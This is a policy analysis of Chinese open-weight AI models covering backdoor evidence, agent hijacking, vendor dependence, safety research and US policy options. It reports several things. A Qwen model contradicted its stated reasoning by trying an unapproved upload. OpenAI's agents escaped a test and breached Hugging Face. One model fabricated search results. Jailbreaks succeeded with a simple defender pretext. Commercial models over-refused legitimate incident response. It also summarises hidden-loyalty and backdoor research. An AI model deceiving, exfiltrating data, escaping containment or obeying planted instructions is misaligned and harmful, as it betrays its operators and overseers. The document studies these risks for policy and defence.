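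Lawfare suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out the worst results. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, which makes 250 runs per set. If the words had no effect and the true rate were always 19%, the highest of the 121 results would still be about 25% by chance. The Tibet result, 27.2%, is somewhat higher, so the words probably had an effect, but a smaller one than the rise from 19% suggests.

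Even if the effect is real, it may not be sabotage. CrowdStrike itself thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could make it worse at related tasks, just as other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A programmer in Tibet would get worse code either way, but only deliberate sabotage would give us reason to suspect that the developer had hidden something else.

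A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only after a particular input. Suppose a model writes safe code except when the request contains a certain company's name. A bank could test it with 100,000 ordinary requests and see nothing wrong. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor in any model, including an American one, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule one out.

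A recent incident shows how hard it is to interpret suspicious behaviour. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that the Canadian AI company Cohere published on 26 October. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's isolated test system blocked the connection.

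Three days later the security company Check Point published a follow-up, in which the model chose varied destinations. That is better explained by the model making up plausible addresses than by a hidden instruction to report to a single place, though it doesn't settle the matter. Cohere also sells models that compete with Qwen. Whatever the cause, an agent that sends files to an address nobody approved can leak a company's data.

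The agencies' September advisory concerns where the models' abilities came from. Its summary makes no claim about backdoors or insecure code, though the advisory is sometimes cited alongside these concerns. It also recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copying less useful, which could make Chinese models less reliable. If this works, a Kenyan hospital that downloads a Chinese model trained on those answers might get flaws that an American company introduced.

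The public evidence supports checking code from R1 and limiting what agents can connect to, but it does not establish that a Chinese developer has put a backdoor in a published model. The House report has a classified annex, so the committees may know of stronger evidence.

### Malicious instructions

A model can comply with malicious instructions in two ways, which harm different people. It may help a criminal with an attack, which mainly harms the criminal's victims. A company's own agent may also follow hidden instructions in an email it reads, which harms the company. CAISI calls this second problem agent hijacking.

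In the September 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. They sent phishing emails and downloaded malware in a simulated environment. When testers used a common method for getting round refusals, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results gave a company choosing an agent to handle its email good reason to avoid R1.

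They were not permanent features of Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open models against attacks designed specifically for it, though not as long as American closed models. The closed models ran with their developers' system-level safeguards, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers without any. The comparison fairly reflects what customers receive, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

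CAISI's results deserve some trust because they have been both favorable and unfavorable to foreign models. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the 2025 findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI still reported GLM-5.2's improvement the following year.

Chinese models have more consistently complied with requests to help carry out attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or other offensive operations. This adds to the risk of misuse, but it gives a company such as Airbnb little reason to expect Kimi to attack the company's systems.

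### How hard a downloaded model is to replace

The House committees compare Chinese AI models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees describe a similar pattern with the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose products were common among American police forces, farmers and utilities by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

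Defenders of open weights reply that a downloaded model gives its supplier much less power than a piece of equipment does. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates from the manufacturer. A copy of Qwen needs nothing from Alibaba, and its owner can retrain it. Much depends on where the copy runs:

| Arrangement | Who receives the data | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer or its government |
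| A copy at a hosting company | The hosting company | The host or its government |
| A copy on the user's own machines | Nobody else, if the user blocks outside connections | Nobody else |

Airbnb uses the second arrangement, with an American host. The House committees themselves accept that hosting the models on American servers makes users' data much less likely to go directly to China. The Qwen incident is a reason to control an agent's connections as well, since a model with internet access could send data out from any server.

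The reply has weaknesses. If Alibaba cannot withdraw a copy, it cannot repair one either, so a flaw may remain for years. Retraining can correct known behaviour, but it is a poor defence against a trigger nobody has found. A government that wanted to remove Chinese models would also have trouble finding them. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, a customer that had banned Chinese AI could have been using Composer without knowing its origin.

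Replacing a known model seems to be much easier than replacing a phone network. DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. But DoorDash had an interest in making its dependence look small, and it has many engineers. A county hospital that bought a finished product from a contractor might need much longer, or might not know how to begin.

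A company that builds on Qwen can also come to depend on it. The company writes its instructions, tests and training examples for Qwen, and its staff learn which mistakes Qwen tends to make. Another model might be just as good, but switching would mean redoing some of this work. The company may therefore wait for the next Qwen, which gives Alibaba some influence over it, because Alibaba could release that version late, keep it closed or charge for it. The tighter licences on some recent models are an early sign of this, although they don't change the terms of versions people already have.

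The leverage this gives China depends on what other open models are available. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models today, a company using Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep its copy or move to Ergo and would lose at most about three months of progress, so a threat to stop would give China little leverage. If American companies had also stopped publishing, the same company would fall further behind every month, and after two years it might accept quite unfavorable terms for a new model.

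Having several Chinese suppliers helps when the problem is with one company. If Alibaba raises its prices, Airbnb can switch to Moonshot or DeepSeek. But Beijing could stop all three from publishing models, so for a government worried about political pressure, six Chinese developers may be little better than one. One good developer in another country would do more to reduce China's leverage, even if almost nobody used its models until they were needed.

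### Countries that want models nobody can switch off

A third country can also worry about depending on the United States. If Brazil runs its tax service on a closed American model, an American company or the American government could cut off access. Using a downloaded Chinese model removes that risk without giving Beijing the same power, because Alibaba cannot shut off a downloaded copy. Downloaded American weights would offer the same protection.

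Singapore built one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION variant* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Anthropic's Claude, objects that such projects import Chinese state influence by default, and adds that critics raise the same structural problem about American models. The objection has some force for political content, but Singapore can test and retrain the model, which it could not do with most closed models.

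Taiwan has more reason to be wary, since China claims its territory and the slant is strongest in Chinese. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has warned that five Chinese models could write code for attacking networks. Many capable models from other countries can do that too, so the warning supports caution about AI in general more than it supports choosing an American supplier.

Weights alone do not make a country independent. If Brazil rents American servers to run Qwen, the US government can still cut it off, and if it buys its own servers, it may need American chips to expand them. It also needs engineers who can test the model in Portuguese and fix it when it fails. In a July 2026 brief on companies selling "sovereign" AI, Meinhardt and colleagues argue that governments should manage their interdependence instead of trying to become fully self-sufficient. For most countries this is the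 more realistic aim. Brazil could keep tested copies of a Chinese and an American model and make sure that its tax service can run on either. This would cost a tiny fraction of what training its own model would.

China's military seems to value the same independence from outside connections. The House committees found a project in its procurement records that required models from four Chinese developers to run on a network isolated from the internet. The committees point out that American companies use some of the same model families, but this is weak evidence that those companies are at risk, because a company and a military can run the same weights without any contact with each other.

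China's experience is perhaps the best evidence that open weights can give the releasing country only limited leverage. Many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's Llama, but within about two years they no longer needed American weights, and Meta could do nothing to stop them. Few countries have China's engineers or computing power, so most will take longer to become independent, and some may never do so. But Alibaba has no more control than Meta did over copies of its models abroad, such as those of Qwen in Singapore.

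## What open weights give to safety research and defence, and whether it matters who supplies them

Safety researchers can study the internals of a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen model, train it to misbehave and keep it unchanged for years, all without the company's permission. Security teams value the same freedom when they need a model to analyse malicious code in private. But if strong Chinese weights are already available, an American release adds less to research and defence, and also adds less harm, because people can use the Chinese models instead.

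### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, but a closed service normally returns only the text. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of GemmaScope, a set of tools for Google's open Gemma models. The tools break activations into patterns that people can recognise more easily, such as one that appears when the text is about a particular city.

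Researchers also need weights to build models with known faults. To find out whether a test for hidden loyalties works, they must try it on a model they know has one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to confess to it. They also published versions based on a smaller Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.

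An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each Llama version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, used another model to write many varied passages for the Llama version to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best tool, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22%. So the most successful auditing method did not need the weights, though it needed a service that allows unusual prompts. The researchers still needed weights to create the faulty models.

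A planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this problem by studying Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. On 90 such questions, asking a model to judge its own answers detected false ones almost as well as asking an uncensored model. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations did about as well with less computation, even though its training examples had nothing to do with China. Several methods made the models more truthful, but none removed every false answer.

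The correct answers in this study came from GPT-4.1-mini, a closed American model, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model, though a second model checked the facts. The study also needed models that already gave false answers, and Chinese models happened to do so because of political censorship, which other countries have good reason to dislike.

Fine-tuning research uses open models heavily, but some of it can be done on closed ones. Qi and colleagues, for example, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Nobody can repeat such an experiment if the company later changes or withdraws the model. Downloaded weights stay the same, and AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights. Another team can rerun a test on exactly the same model, but it can't repeat the model's training without the data and code, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk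 Management Framework* acknowledges.

### Discounting harm and benefit alike

In the earlier example, shortening the foreign lag from six months to three reduced the harm added by an American release from 12 incidents to three. A shorter lag also reduces the research added by the release. Suppose the American model lets safety researchers complete two extra useful studies a month until a foreign equivalent arrives. A four-month lag would add eight studies, and a one-month lag would add two.

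Harm and benefit both fall by three quarters. A laboratory that cites Kimi to argue that its own release would do little harm cannot fairly claim the full research benefit. The rival's releases make the decision matter less, but they don't by themselves make a bad release good. The same discount applies to Chinese releases. A Chinese model that takes the lead adds more to both research and misuse than an American model that is catching up.

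But researchers do not treat Chinese and American models as perfect substitutes. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used language models in their research. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 22% used Qwen, 8.6% Llama and 0.7% OpenAI's gpt-oss. These figures cover all of science, and safety research may differ.

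Model choice differs greatly between countries, which the averages do not show. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones. Habit, language and workplace rules could all explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a new American model would probably reach some researchers who would not have used a Chinese one.

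Much of this research also doesn't need the strongest model. *AuditBench* used Llama 3.3, which was more than a year old when the paper came out, and Casademunt and colleagues did most of their work on models that fit on a single graphics processor. But they checked their best methods on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a more capable one. The need for such checks is a reason to have some strong open models, but a weak reason to publish one that is much better at hacking than anything already public.

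### What an American release could still add

The research benefit lasts longest when a release includes something its rivals leave out, such as the training data. O'Brien and colleagues had to control their models' training data to study what happens when a model never learns dangerous biology. Nobody could run that experiment on a Qwen model that has already been trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes additional benefits of sharing data, code, evaluation tools and documentation.

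Intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, are useful for similar reasons. If a finished model lies about its mistakes, researchers can use checkpoints to find out whether it started while learning from ordinary text or during later training. The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints for its OLMo models. A weaker model with full documentation could therefore help researchers more than a stronger one without it, and would be less useful to attackers. If a government wants to pay for safety research, funding a well-documented model seems better than funding another undocumented one as capable as the best open ones.

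A second benefit would come from open models trained by the methods closed laboratories use. Casademunt and colleagues mention that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user could not check. A detector that works on Qwen's political falsehoods might miss this kind of dishonesty. If Anthropic published a small model trained in the same way as Claude, outsiders could test this, even if the model were far too weak to be dangerous. This would help only if researchers used the model, and the low figure for gpt-oss, the open model from a leading closed laboratory, suggests that many would not. However, gpt-oss had been public for less than a year when Dunivin collected the data, and papers take time to write.

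Some users may be unable to run Chinese weights. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, says that the United States currently has few restrictions on access to them, but a defence contractor's customers may still forbid their use. If that contractor cannot use Kimi, a weaker American model is as valuable to it as if Kimi had never been released. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese ministry that is not allowed to run Llama. A developer can also serve such users by giving them a private copy of a closed model, so they need a permitted supplier more than they need published weights. Publication is more practical for small agencies that no developer would negotiate with.

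Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues more broadly that the United States has enough safety expertise and computing capacity (an estimated 75% of the world's total) that it could develop safeguards that are hard to remove, share them with China and spread them through its own releases. Only spreading them this way requires a frontier release, because a safeguard in an American model protects only the people who choose that model. Researchers can develop and share data filters using small models.

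### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a well-documented case of an open model helping a defender. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked the company from 9 to 13 July. They used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through its internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 actions.

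Hugging Face's security staff wanted to use language models to analyse this log. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried commercial frontier models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the provider's safeguards blocked much of the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

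The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The credentials in the log also never left the company's systems, as they would have with a model on somebody else's servers.

People have drawn larger conclusions from this episode than it supports. The title of Wei (2026), *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack, whereas Hugging Face credits the model with the forensic analysis. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), China's state-run Global Times quoted experts who saw the episode as proof of the value of China's open approach. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*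 (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform.

In reaching his conclusion, Sacks ignores what the refusals are for. A provider that accepted any attack code from anyone who claimed to be a defender would also help attackers, who can make the same claim. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards, and Axios reported that saying "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks" was sometimes enough. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and has a commercial interest in them, wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model, check it and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

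GLM-5.2 was only about a month old at the time. If Z.ai had kept it closed, Hugging Face could have tried gpt-oss or an older Chinese model, and that might have been enough, since sorting through a log is easier than planning an attack. But the security company Graphistry had said in June that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, so the release probably did help. Because GLM-5.2 was already available, an equally good American open model would have added very little for Hugging Face that week.

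The job did not require a Chinese model. Sherman argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. That objection was fair in July, but it is weaker now that Meta and Amazon have published strong models, provided those models will do the work or the defender has retrained them to do it.

The supplier's country would matter more if the suspected attacker worked for that country's government. A hidden trigger could in principle make a model overlook certain evidence, and running the model on an isolated server would not prevent that. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 has such a trigger. Still, an American company using it to investigate a suspected Chinese state attack would be wise to check the results with a model from another country, as would a Chinese bank using an American model to investigate a suspected American state attack.

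### Giving vetted defenders closed models first

Developers can also help defenders through trusted-access programmes, which keep a model closed but give approved security teams early access or fewer refusals. The best evidence for such programmes comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

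Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also describes the company's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. That number was bound to rise because the usual 90-day repair period had only begun. But a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

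This is a strong argument against publishing such a model immediately. When fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, giving everyone the model mostly adds to the known flaws that nobody has fixed, and attackers need only one. Keeping the model closed at first gives maintainers time to fix the flaws.

The programmes reach few organisations directly. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, two hundred partners would be 0.1% of it. That share understates the protection, because when Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people in countries with no partner.

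Mozilla's access does not help a hospital that has to examine its own logs after a break-in. The hospital needs a model that it can use immediately, even outside office hours, that will analyse malicious code, and that keeps patients' data on site. Approval granted after an attack is of little use for investigating it. OpenAI's trusted-access programme, for example, had been running since February but admitted Hugging Face only after the breach (OpenAI, 2026).

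Joining a programme may not end the refusals either. In August OpenAI introduced two levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each version responded to requests for advanced security work:

| Version | Who could use it | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level cyber safeguards | Vetted defenders, lower level | 2% |
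| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders, higher level | 95% |

Removing the filters around the model made almost no difference, presumably because most refusals came from the model's own safety tuning. The figures show that "trusted access" can mean very different things, but not whether the lower level would have helped Hugging Face read its log, because some requests were for ways to get past a login or combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI also lets companies such as CrowdStrike use the models in services for their own clients, which could bring them to many organisations that would never apply for access themselves.

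Governments can take this access away. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Lawfare reports that the models returned on 1 July, eight days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A defender in Seoul or São Paulo has to consider that access could be blocked again during an attack. A downloaded model is a sensible backup, even if it is several months behind.

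That backup does not have to be a frontier model. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in AISI's hacking tests. Hugging Face's experience supports keeping some capable open models available. This is compatible with keeping the strongest models closed until maintainers have caught up, which the Glasswing results support.

### Whether structured access could replace publication

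Structured access gives selected outsiders more than an ordinary customer gets, without giving them a copy of the weights. A government institute might send requests to a version without refusals, read some of its activations or fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

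| Level | What testers can do | Information they receive | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also see some internal data, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
| 3 | Also read all activations and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Major jumps, or when the release depends on the result |

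The third level would allow much of the research described above to be done on the models that matter most. Experiments on Qwen cannot establish whether Claude has a hidden fault, so structured access to a closed model is better for testing it than publishing some other model.

In practice, outside testers have mostly had the first level of access, limited information that they often cannot verify, and days instead of weeks. Apollo, a research group, and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test with limited access can easily miss a dangerous ability, and the developer may then release the model with more confidence than the test justifies.

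Testers have also lacked lasting access to the same version of a model, which Charnock and colleagues consider important for repeating results. A developer could fix this by promising to keep each major model available to researchers for, say, five years after replacing it. Deeper access is harder to arrange because testers could leak the developer's secrets and supervising them takes staff time. Encrypted systems can let outsiders study a model without copying it, but they still need to become more efficient for large computations.

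Government institutes have had better access to closed models than most outside researchers. OpenAI announced that it had given CAISI and AISI its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to test the model's hacking ability and safeguards. But AISI, which has better access than almost any other outside body, says that some of its Model Transparency team's work still requires open weights. Structured access is therefore unlikely to meet the needs of researchers unknown to American laboratories, such as a doctoral student in Nairobi.

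The developer of a closed model also chooses who can study it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. The agreement let them examine an incident that no open model could have helped them understand, but OpenAI made it only after the breach. A researcher with downloaded weights can look for faults before anything goes wrong and publish the findings even if the developer would prefer otherwise.

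## What governments can do when the weights come from abroad

Governments outside China can't decide whether Moonshot publishes its next model. They can restrict who uses it in their own countries, make later models harder to build, support an alternative, regulate their own developers, prepare for misuse or negotiate with Beijing. Washington has tried or considered all of these, and some of them work against each other.

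Many of the American proposals appear in the November report on Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry also covered American policy, including whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, which cover building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, strengthening defences, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. Two committee chairmen cannot enact these on their own, so for now the recommendations are requests to the administration and the rest of Congress.

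### Restricting the use of Chinese models

A government has the most freedom over what it buys for itself. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party without special approval, MeriTalk reported. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The House chairmen now also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contractors' work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

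Enforcing such a rule requires finding the models, and Cursor's customers did not know that Composer 2 came from Moonshot. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed tying Defense Department contracts to a similar list. But a supplier may not know where a model came from if, for example, it bought software from a start-up that fine-tuned a file a volunteer had renamed.

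The rule would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 began as Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek and then Perplexity trained further. A rule based only on the original developer would allow it, while a rule against any training by a Chinese developer would ban it.

The administration is considering a milder measure for private companies. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that officials may require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage it without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure might embarrass a consumer brand into switching, but would probably matter less to a company that sells software to other businesses. It would at least produce better adoption figures than the records of three companies can.

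The Commerce Department's Entity List does little to keep Chinese models out, because it restricts exports to listed companies, not downloads from them. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a company on the list. Z.ai is on it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model. Many people expected Washington to list more Chinese developers over distillation, but Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not done so by mid-October.

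Treasury sanctions would go further. In July, Bessent threatened them against laboratories that had built models on "theft". According to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, he also suggested putting pressure on American users, because "you can't use counterfeit goods". Sanctions could stop American companies from paying for a Chinese developer's service or signing the hosting agreements that Kimi K3's licence requires of large hosts. They would have much less effect on a company that already has Qwen's weights and pays Alibaba nothing. The law behind most sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

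Some people in Washington want a general ban. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes a split between those who want to keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure altogether and software developers who now rely on them. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning the models nor ignoring their security risks would serve American interests.

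A U.S. ban on foreign weights would face a serious free-speech challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to receive foreign communist propaganda. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts might treat weights differently, because people can't read them the way they read source code.

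The U.S. government's best precedent for restricting Chinese models is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the Court relied on the data TikTok collects about Americans. That reasoning applies much better to DeepSeek's own chat service than to a copy of Qwen on a private American server, which need not send any data to Alibaba. To restrict such copies, the government would need another justification, such as hidden triggers in the weights, and the public evidence for those is weak.

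Enforcement would be difficult too. Customs officers can stop a Chinese car at a port, but a model is a file that people in dozens of countries can copy and rename. The government could more easily pressure the large American companies that host models. Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If hosts dropped those models, some customers would switch to American ones, but others might move to a foreign host or even the developer's own service in China, where their data would be less safe.

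A ban on Chinese open-weight models could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, because companies like Airbnb would obey it. It would do almost nothing to reduce misuse, since criminal gangs would ignore it, and it would take models away from defenders like Hugging Face.

### Controlling what Chinese developers need

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Controls on a finished model can be very blunt even when the model is closed. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including one inside the United States, could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for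 everyone, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

Controls have a better chance of working before a model exists, when a Chinese developer still needs chips, rented computing power and perhaps answers from American models. Chips are physical goods, so officials can trace at least some of the shipments. Rented computing is harder to control, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to address this by making foreign data centres identify such customers. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would also restrict remote use.

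Export controls could delay dangerous abilities in Chinese open models, which would give defenders more time. They cannot affect models that people have already downloaded. Their effect on whether Chinese companies publish weights is uncertain, since a shortage of computing power gives those companies a reason to let others run their models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that Washington abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs.

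Distillation is the hardest of these to control by law. Fedasiuk thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. A ban would also apply to American companies, which distil their own models and Chinese ones. Fedasiuk would instead sanction laboratories that use fraud to extract answers on an industrial scale.

This distinction is sensible because thousands of false accounts leave evidence, while training on a few answers looks like ordinary use. But sanctions would be more convincing if the government published its evidence, which Kratsios did not do when he accused Moonshot. The House chairmen also want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, a trade that is probably easier to trace than copied answers.

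American companies are already acting without a law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can help extract a model's reasoning. It also strengthened the isolation between its models. Honest customers lose some flexibility as a result.

Even blocking distillation completely would only slow Chinese developers, not stop them. Brookings argues that distillation does not fully explain their progress, and Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks.

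### Building an American alternative

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers free to keep their models closed but promised a supportive environment for open ones. It also recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. Just Security observes that Washington and Beijing have both settled on open-source models and government help for exports.

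The House chairmen asked the administration to support American developers of open-weight models more directly, by giving them access to federal computing resources and instructing agencies to use their products. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in early September on legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

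Money alone may not persuade businesses to switch, because they also want to know that newer versions will follow. Meta released strong weights in October and Amazon in December, but Meta had recently given up on open models and could do so again. The Hudson Institute therefore calls for American and allied developers to release open models on a dependable schedule.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests how Congress could get such a schedule without paying for it. The leading laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being sued for collusion. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed an independent risk evaluation. Hosting companies would then compete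 to offer the models, pushing prices down towards the cost of computing.

The safe harbour may not be enough to persuade American laboratories to give up valuable weights. According to Brookings, they already share information about distillation, so the legal protection would cover something they partly do anyway. A laboratory that would rather keep its model closed might also make little effort to pass the evaluation. Congress could respond by suspending the safe harbour for any laboratory that fails repeatedly, although that might push an evaluator to pass a dangerous model.

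An American open model adds much to the risk of misuse only if it is better than other open models at something dangerous, such as hacking. A government that mainly wants to reduce dependence on China should therefore fund models that are cheap to run, work well in many languages and are thoroughly documented. Airbnb, for example, needs a model that answers guests well, which doesn't require hacking ability.

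### Conditions on American releases

The administration's voluntary review of advanced models has so far left out open weights. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but says there is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. Just Security published a warning that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. These positions are compatible, because testing a model before publication is a much smaller step than shutting down development.

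Several bills would give the government more information or power. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A Democratic lawmaker hopes to add rules on keeping models contained during tests, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another bill would put CAISI into law, making the testing centre harder for an administration to close (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

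Another bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This could work for a closed model, but for an open one, officials could at most order the developer to stop distributing the weights. The power would therefore not be of much use unless it applied before release.

Export law is a poor substitute for a testing rule. American export regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has published. If Congress changed that, developers would have to check who was downloading a model. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. A domestic rule that delayed or blocked publication would face a free-speech challenge.

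A short delay can be useful, but its value depends on how far behind the rival is. In the earlier example, where China lags by six months, delaying the American release by two months prevents six of the 12 added incidents. If the lag is three months, a one-month delay prevents all three added incidents, and a second month only leaves the Chinese model without an American competitor for longer. The delay should therefore last only while it keeps attackers from gaining a dangerous skill or gives defenders time to make repairs.

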